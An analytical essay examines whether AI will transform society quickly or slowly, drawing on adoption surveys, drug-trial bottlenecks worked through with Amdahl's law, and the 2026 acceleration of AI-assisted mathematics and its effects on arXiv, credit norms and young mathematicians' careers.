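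For firms, the longest series comes from a US Census Bureau survey. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function, so the later figures don't continue the earlier ones. On the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees the share is about 41%, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, worked out from the Bureau's data. (Since 19 October the survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order, which may not help comparisons either.)

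Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found a much higher adoption rate, 69% of firms. They note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on whom researchers ask and how. The 69% is less impressive given that the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

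No survey directly measures how many firms have reorganised around AI, but survey answers suggest that the number is small. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at typical US firms as "widespread but shallow". *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that even frequent users of AI mainly told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, and that most saw no change in how they collaborate. This closely resembles the early use of electricity in factories, when an electric motor replaced the steam engine but the work was not reorganised around it.

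AI is spreading faster than electricity did, though. Nineteen years after the first generating stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, workers were using generative AI in 6.3% of work hours. The comparison is crude because the two percentages measure different things, but it suggests that AI is spreading at least five times as fast. Electric motors took about twenty more years to supply half of factory power. At five times that speed, workers would be using AI in half of all work hours by about 2030. That could change offices within a single presidential term, and it would contradict most of the strong form of the picture, in which society stays much the same throughout.

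### What shows up in the economy

So far the economic effects come more from building AI than from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former White House economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American GDP, and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

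These numbers leave out any gain in productivity, which Furman thinks has begun but calls "debatable and not large". Brynjolfsson, who helped devise the J-curve, is more confident. He said in February 2026 that the United States was moving into the curve's "harvest phase" (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also sees signs of AI's effect in revised national data. Carollo and colleagues disagree, because most of the recent pickup in productivity seems to have started before generative AI spread.

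If all the time that workers in the survey say they save had gone into extra output, the gain would be a little over 2% in three and a half years, or about 0.6% a year. This rough estimate leaves out better work and new products, and workers may not have spent all the saved time working. A gain of that size would matter a good deal if it lasted, but economists could easily disagree for years about whether it had happened.

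The clearest sign of social change is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs AI could affect most with workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. Relative to past trends, employment in the exposed jobs was about 15% lower in July 2025 and 19% lower in June 2026. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer people, and the economists found no widespread job losses. They warn that the comparison doesn't prove AI is the cause, because the gap shrinks once they allow for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use.

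Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 and didn't find one. Their result and that of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen can both be right, since a graduate who fails to get a job in software may take one in a shop. But if Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen are picking up an effect of AI, a technology can start to close off entry-level jobs while most firms still report no gain in productivity. In that case, a slow J-curve would protect young people less than it protects firms that have stopped hiring at entry level.

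### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view of AI on this sort of history. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people and organisations take up at their own pace, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They reject both hopeful and frightening accounts that treat AI as something like a new species. They expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations have to learn what the tool is good for and then change how they work.

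Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put the view somewhat differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI changes society. Their evidence includes a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

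They classify views on AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. They place many AI company chiefs among those who take only the potential seriously, and cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay lists bottlenecks and offers a theory of how they work. He differs from them mainly in expecting AI to get around most of these obstacles within a decade.

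They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and use bottlenecks to keep things as they are. One example they give is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They say that anyone who finds a bottleneck should then ask whether people can widen it. So the leading defenders of slow diffusion predict a slow society but want its institutions to change faster, and they have founded a research organisation partly to work out how.

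oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Perhaps so, but that tells us nothing about how long it takes a hospital to change its records system.

### If AI does the work of adoption

A better reply is that the lag may be shorter for AI because, unlike an electric motor, it could help redesign the workplace around itself. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, could order the materials and direct the people doing the work. It could also write the software that connects a firm's old systems, draft the new procedures and train the staff. A firm might even use it much like a remote employee, which would require little redesign.

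This reply seems right about the part of the lag that comes from not knowing what to do. How much AI shortens the whole lag depends on the other causes. Suppose a company needs ten years to reorganise around a new technology. Four of those years go on design, software and training, and six go on waiting for leases and contracts to run out, persuading managers to give up their departments and learning which results to trust. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the reorganisation takes 6.4 years, and even if AI does that part instantly, it still takes six. To finish sooner, the company would have to shorten the second part too, and persuading people is one of the things Amodei lists as slow.

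New companies can avoid even this obstacle. A firm built around AI has no old departments to persuade, just as a manufacturer building a new plant in 1920 had no belts to remove. If such firms are much cheaper to run, they can take customers from the old ones faster than the old ones can reorganise. Regulated industries and public services would adopt AI more slowly, since nobody can simply start a rival court or tax office. But adoption would speed up because existing employers failed, and many people would lose their jobs while the technology spread. Optimists who rely on new firms to deliver the benefits on time therefore can't also expect working life to change gradually.

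Slow adoption is a credible reason to expect society to stay familiar, but the cures and growth in the optimistic essays depend on the same hospitals, firms and households. If these take decades to change, most people will wait decades for much of what the essays promise.

How bad this is depends on the kind of delay. Suppose inventors make a century's worth of progress between 2030 and 2040, and every invention then takes fifteen years to spread. The benefits and the disruption both arrive between 2045 and 2055, later but still compressed into a decade, and society has fifteen years' notice. This outcome fits the weak form of the picture.

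The delay does more to keep society familiar if organisations can absorb only so much change at once. A hospital reorganising itself around one invention probably can't also reorganise itself around nine others, because the same managers and nurses have to do all the work. The other inventions would then have to wait, and a century of laboratory progress might take most of a century to reach everyone else. Inventions that require little change from their users, such as a new pill, have the best chance of spreading sooner.

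## Whether medicine can advance tenfold through slow institutions

Amodei notes that medicines have an unusually good record of reaching patients once they exist. The delay comes earlier, while companies spend years showing regulators that a drug works and is safe. He is most confident of a tenfold speed-up in medicine, but it is also among the most heavily regulated parts of science, so if slow institutions hold back fast inventions anywhere, they should do so there.

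### How a slow step limits the whole

Suppose nobody can speed up a share s of a project's time, while the rest goes k times faster. The whole project then goes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In any project whose steps follow one another, the speed-up can never exceed 1/s, however large k becomes.

Take a drug that needs ten years, of which 2.5 go on laboratory work and 7.5 on trials and review, so that s is 0.75:

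| | Laboratory (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Laboratory ten times faster | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 1.3 |
| Trials and review cut to one year | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 8 |

Making laboratory work ten times faster would speed up the whole process by a factor of only about 1.3, and making it infinitely fast would raise that to 1.33. Shortening trials helps much more. But both changes together give a factor of only eight, because a tenfold speed-up would leave one year for the whole process, and the shortened trials alone would take that long.

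The 7.5-year figure is realistic. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the American or European system. McKinsey's *Vaccine development and the two-hour marathon* puts the average for all new drugs since 2000 at about ten years from the first human tests to approval.

### Whether the laboratory can go ten times faster

Amodei bases his tenfold figure on how biologists make their biggest discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system,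 since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The research that led to CRISPR looks more promising in hindsight than it would have in 1990, when nobody knew which of the many odd facts about bacteria would matter. Still, millions of AI systems working around the clock could follow up far more of them than biologists can now.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology but thinks many of the obstacles are physical. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Researchers have to test a plant gene in a bacterium to find out whether it will work there. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining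 an experiment. A robot would have caught the problem only if it could notice an oily film in a dish. McCarty also suggests ways around some of these delays, such as replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one that divides in under ten.

If half of all laboratory time is spent waiting for cells, and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the laboratory becomes only 1.8 times faster. The ten-year drug project then speeds up by a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.3. How much AI speeds up laboratories matters less to patients than one might expect, because the trials take so much longer than the laboratory work.

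Jack Scannell, a former drug-industry analyst, told Decoding Bio in *a conversation with jack scannell* that drug research had come to produce less for the effort put in, even as scientists became far more efficient at reading DNA, analysing proteins and designing drugs by computer. He thinks a major reason is the gap between laboratory models of a disease and real patients. Amodei hopes AI will narrow that gap by developing animal tests, cell tests or simulations that better predict what happens in people. If it did, fewer drugs would fail in trials, which would help more than finding candidates faster.

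### Waiting for bodies and waiting for paperwork

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises the FDA's outline of the three phases of drug trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 tests the drug in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years.

Testing a drug takes time partly because doctors have to wait to see how patients fare and partly because of administrative work. Rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine, faces both kinds of delay. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that, according to PharmaVoice, typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis even with existing drugs. In the Phase 3 trial, each patient takes rentosertib or a placebo for a year so that doctors can see the drug's effects over that period. The first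 patient started in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. That leaves about two years for everything else, including finding some 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China, or about seven per hospital.

Administrative delay also varies between countries. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase 1 trials may take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China, a gap that biology doesn't explain. The agency blames ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals and slow recruitment for delays after it allows a trial. It also says companies lose time beforehand by submitting more data than they need to, for fear that it will put the trial on hold.

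Each patient in rentosertib's trial takes the drug for a year, about a third of the trial's length. If the same proportion held across all 7.5 years of trials and review, eliminating administrative delays would cut that period to 2.5 years. With a tenfold faster laboratory as well, the whole project would take 2.75 years, making it about 3.6 times as fast. This is a rough guess from one trial, but it suggests that institutional delays account for a good part of the shortfall from a tenfold speed-up, and that removing them entirely would still not achieve it.

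### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

The statistics support Amodei's point that very effective drugs get through trials faster. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to measure its small benefit. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

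In the two main trials of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. Fifteen patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. The drug's owner, Takeda, nevertheless has Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

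One reason to test so many people is safety. However well a drug works, a company must give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Doctors also want to know whether a new drug works better than the old one. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for its closest rival.

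Chemists identified the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in 2020, and the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, even with a priority review. The process will have taken about seven years for a drug with a very large effect. Psoriasis rarely kills and has other treatments, so regulators have little reason to take risks. A cure for a deadly cancer would probably be approved faster. But regulators would also have little reason to take risks with a drug against ageing, because healthy people would take it for decades and would want to be very sure it was safe.

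### Nine months in 2020

Amodei's other example is the COVID vaccines, which regulators authorised in about nine months. According to Asterisk's *from warp speed to 100 days*, Moderna needed 65 days from receiving the virus's genetic sequence to starting the first human trial. Authorisation took another 270 days, most of them spent on trials. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have made the project only about 1.2 times faster.

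Companies and regulators did in months what usually takes years when they developed and approved Covid-19 vaccines, but they had unusual advantages. A vaccine trial can end once enough volunteers have caught the disease, which happened quickly in the autumn of 2020 because the virus was widespread. Governments had also paid to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug for Alzheimer's disease could not have ended so quickly, because the disease develops over decades.

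Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months. Researchers could have saved some time with challenge trials, in which they give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that running these trials sooner could have delivered the vaccines a few months earlier and saved hundreds of thousands or even millions of lives. Ethical concerns slowed the trials down, so some delays that look biological depend on which risks a society lets volunteers take.

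Medicine moved quickly in 2020 because its institutions did too, so the pandemic is better evidence for Amodei's forecast of cures than for the picture of fast technology in a slow society.

### Many drugs, few rounds

In arguing that many drugs can go through trials side by side, Amodei also assumes that each drug takes about a year and each problem takes "a few tries."

Running projects in parallel produces more drugs, but it doesn't give researchers more chances to learn from one result before designing the next trial. If each project takes 7.75 years, a thousand laboratories can produce a thousand drugs in a decade, but they can complete only one round. Three successive projects, each depending on the one before, would take 23 years. At 1.25 years each, they would take less than four. Amodei's calculation therefore works if trials take about a year, but not at their present length.

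Scientists can sometimes run tests in parallel instead of in successive rounds. If they have ten theories of what causes Alzheimer's disease, they can test drugs based on all ten at once instead of waiting for each to fail. Parallel testing doesn't help with an eleventh theory that nobody would think of until the first ten had failed. Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, and a very capable AI might think of the eleventh theory at the start. But the gap Scannell describes between disease models and people is a reason to expect that some lessons will come only from patients.

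Parallel trials also compete for patients. Testing ten drugs for pulmonary fibrosis, each in a trial the size of rentosertib's, would require 3,200 people with an uncommon disease, and AI can't increase the number of patients.

### "Jam or overload"

By June 2026 Amodei sounded more worried about institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he attributed the 7 to 8 years partly to regulators' assumption that new drugs often don't work and often have serious safety problems. AI should produce more and better candidates, and some of the better ones will qualify for smaller trials and quicker approval under existing rules. But without reforms, he wrote, AI "will simply jam or overload this system".

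If companies submit drugs faster than an agency can review them, the delay grows. Suppose an agency has enough staff to review 100 drugs a year, and companies begin submitting 1,000. After a year, 900 drugs will be waiting, and a company that submits another will wait nine years.

His main proposal is that agencies decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations and analysis in place of slower tests, to avoid years of argument once the methods work. AI predictions of a drug's toxicity, for example, might replace some animal tests. Synthetic control arms, which are comparison groups built from existing data, could let researchers recruit perhaps half as many patients.

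Both ideas reduce work and recruitment, but they don't make a disease progress faster. To shorten the biological wait, he suggests surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a change in the blood, that stand in for a later outcome such as death. These could help a great deal, particularly with ageing. But researchers would first have to show that the early sign predicts the later outcome, which could itself take decades for a new kind of drug against ageing, unless old medical records happened to contain the answer.

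Amodei thus no longer defends the premise that slow institutions don't delay fast inventions, at least for drug agencies as they are. The cures in his 2024 essay now depend on quick reform of the agencies that approve them. He calls the reforms "relatively simple". Each may be, but agencies would have to make them before seeing most of the drugs that justify them.

### What regulators have done so far

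American regulators have started trying to speed up drug development. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out some animal tests, and that June it created a voucher for selected companies, promising them a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In June 2026 the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical research. As part of it, the FDA clarified how much manufacturing data companies need before a first human trial. Companies that submit only the required data can save 6 to 12 months, according to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026).

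The agency also proposed a pilot in which research institutions such as university hospitals help companies prepare their applications for first human trials. It asked for public comments in June and formally launched the pilot on 15 September, as Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*. Twelve weeks is quick for a government agency. The FDA said it was moving quickly because of competition from China, and did not mention an expected large increase in drugs designed by AI.

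If these early-stage changes work as well as anyone could hope, companies would save a year on data, and American Phase 1 trials would shrink from two years to China's nine months. That would cut the ten-year project by 27 months, to 7.75 years, the same saving as from a tenfold faster laboratory. This is a real improvement, but it's a speed-up of only 1.3, and Phases 2 and 3 would still lie ahead. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, doubts that the plan will remove even the avoidable delays.

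The FDA has made less progress with AI itself. It has proposed another pilot, on how AI could improve early-phase trials. RAPS reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that companies and academics have asked the agency to explain the pilot's purpose and how it will measure success.

### How AI-designed drugs are doing

As of November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. Zasocitinib is the closest, but calling it an AI drug is questionable. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

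Rentosertib has a better claim, since AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This is promising, but small trials often overstate a drug's benefit. Other candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) counts it among the field's high-profile setbacks.

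*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) reports that molecules from companies built around AI passed Phase 1 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average. They passed Phase 2 only about 40% of the time, which is roughly average, though the Phase 2 sample was small. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25–30% pass Phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. Raising only the Phase 1 rate, to 85%, would increase that to about 8%.

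AI has become good at designing molecules that are safe enough to test, but it is still much worse at choosing ones that cure people. In September 2026 a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", as Primack and Rychlewski (2026) reported in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. A co-author of the *Nature Reviews* paper wrote in the Timmerman Report that AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, worked on a problem with unusually suitable data. The data are much poorer for most of the problems that determine whether a drug helps patients. Santoro (2026) adds that the search for molecules, which AI has transformed, was never the stage where most of the money goes or most drugs fail.

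Investors disagree about how much AI will help. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once it has more data on cells and populations, though he also wants regulatory reform. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will help with statistics and paperwork but not with the expensive job of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites. Some AI companies are trying to predict trial results by simulating the trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) illustrates what such predictions could be worth with a muscular dystrophy drug that failed a late-stage trial after Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year.

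These results are weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because they arrive years after the AI used to develop the drugs. A drug that finishes Phase 3 in 2026 usually began with the AI of about 2020, which could do little of a biologist's work, while Amodei is forecasting what happens when AI can do nearly all of it. Drugs designed with the AI of 2026 will mostly report Phase 3 results in the 2030s, unless trials get faster.

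### Weak links in the whole economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives a more general version of the bottleneck argument. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which are hard to automate. If the tasks can't easily replace one another, the automated ones become so cheap that they account for a shrinking share of spending. Growth then depends on progress in the tasks that are still hard to automate.

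Charles Jones now calls the hard tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he observes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times more transistors than it did in the 1970s, yet they aren't 100 million times more productive. The formula for the drug project gives a similar answer for the economy if shares of output replace shares of time. Software is about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. In the working-paper version, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

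How long that takes is very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model from the history of automation in the United States. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in one of its results output is just 4% higher by 2040. In the model's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that even this is too slow and expects at least 30%, arguing that machines will take over the slow tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. All of them could accept the formula and still disagree this much, because they differ on how long s will stay large.

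Clinical trials are an unusual weak link because they need patients' bodies as well as people's work. AI could do the work of the staff who run a trial, but it could replace the patients only with a simulation good enough to stand in for their bodies. Nobody can yet simulate even a single bacterium accurately.

Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, since damaging one link can break a whole chain. A new vaccine has to pass every phase of testing, but someone who uses AI to make a new virus doesn't need anyone's approval. Amodei similarly worries about benefits arriving late while the risks grow, and he argues for faster drug approval partly because it would help defend against biological attacks.

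## Mathematics in 2026, a field where progress did speed up

Unlike medical treatments, proofs don't have to be tested on patients. In 2026 mathematics sped up by more than the factor of ten that Amodei expects for medicine. It is probably the closest example so far of a real compressed century, though only in one field. This section therefore looks at what happened to the institutions around it.

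The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

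### How much faster

Solving one famous problem could be a fluke, so a count over many problems is better evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them. AI and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

Half a year brought at least as much progress as those 34 years, a speed-up of at least 68 times over that baseline. A stricter baseline is the best single year before 2026, when mathematicians resolved four of the problems. The 2026 rate of 64 a year is 16 times that, which is still more than Amodei's factor of ten.

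Neither rate can last, because the list has at most 68 problems left, and at 64 a year they would be gone in about 13 months. Tao (2026) argued in September that people are now using up good open problems faster than they can replace them. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but nobody would learn anything from the answers to most such problems. The count also gives equal weight to an answer that starts a new field and one that only settles an old question.

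djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it tried. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, and OpenAI could afford more than 3,600 failed attempts, which no university department could.

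### Checking a proof and understanding it

Proofs could arrive this quickly because computers can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a machine to verify each one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and other people's computers had checked it in under 48 hours. In terms of the bottleneck formula, almost none of the work had to wait for anything outside a computer.

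People still have to check that the Lean version of a problem matches the original. Leech and colleagues note that 42% of the October results came with complete Lean certificates, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use their AI agents on 57,410 open problems, has Lean statements for 1,939 of them so far.

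Without Lean, checking takes a lot of people. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes 30 mathematicians gathering at Harvard in 2026 to grade the answers of four AI systems to ten problems. (Between them the systems passed on seven.)

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 23 years to finish, so somebody has to find the ideas in it by other means. After the October release, the mathematician Henry Wilton expected it to take months to check and digest just the dozen or so results he cared about (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

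This delay matters to everyone else because it comes before any practical use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct application for the October results, but he had no doubt that practical uses would follow if the right mathematicians came to understand the ideas (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). AI could perhaps do this work too, but it would then have to find uses for the ideas as well as prove theorems. So far, mathematics has made decades' worth of progress in theorems, with almost no effect that a household would notice.

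### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is the website where mathematicians, and scientists in several other fields, post papers before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteers look over each submission. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions thus took eight years to double and then only two years to almost double again.

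arXiv has changed its rules roughly as fast as AI has advanced. On 1 October it announced a limit of two submissions per person per month, effective the same day. This was the fourth tightening in about a year, according to Gault (2026). In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January it began requiring an existing author to vouch for each new one, and in May it introduced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

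The limit didn't stop the growth. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October, about 4% more than in September. One month is too little to judge by, and the figure might have been higher without the limit. But the rule has an obvious gap, which telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

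Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. This is a fair description of arXiv, which calls the limit a stopgap while it works out something better. It is less true of mathematics as a whole, because authors can publish elsewhere. OpenAI put its 722 October papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Under the limit of two a month, one person would have needed thirty years to post them all on arXiv.

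Within weeks, everything that could happen to an overloaded drug agency happened to arXiv in a milder form. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers could be delayed by days or weeks. arXiv also rewrote its rules, and the year's biggest release of mathematics didn't need its approval.

Mathematicians caused only part of this. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while total submissions doubled, so the limit is better evidence about scientific publishing in general than about mathematics.

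### Who gets the credit

Software such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't settle who deserves credit, which can depend on who knew what and when. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

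The Yang–Mills result led to a milder dispute. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also reports the committee's complaint that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

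Five weeks at most is very quick for checking a solution to half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Experts spent about three years checking Grigori Perelman's proof of another, the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003. Computer checking probably explains much of the difference. The experts who checked the 2026 result also worked as a special committee instead of waiting for a journal to find referees.

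Many mathematicians dislike the new way of working, and within a few months they were arguing publicly about norms of credit and courtesy that had been stable for generations. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* opposed a Caltech contest in which people would use $2 million of AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI to work on open problems. It complains that AI companies take the prestige of new theorems and leave mathematicians to check and explain them without pay. A new group, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned OpenAI's October release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for it. Aaronson thought this objection was silly, and imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those identities, but he agreed that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better.

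### Journals, jobs, degrees and prizes

The formal parts of the profession, such as journals, seem to have changed much less. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (the field's highest honour), wrote of an OpenAI proof in May that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. In October theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University on a colleague who found one of the new papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Both men were applying the old standard that a paper must be correct, important and readable. Wilton complained, however, that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals.

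The best evidence on jobs is a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, reported in Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). Of those surveyed, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

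The survey has several weaknesses. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, most of them in the United States. It spread through departmental email lists and group chats, and people who are upset about AI are probably more likely to fill in a form about it. A fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as one from 90% to 10%. On the other hand, almost everyone answered between 17 September and 6 October, before OpenAI's big release and well before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have been worse by December.

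Mathematicians' behaviour has changed along with their mood, at least a little. DeepTech reports that about 17% of the respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and that more than half of those who use AI for research don't enjoy using it. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen of Paul Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them. On the day he received the Fields Medal in July, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

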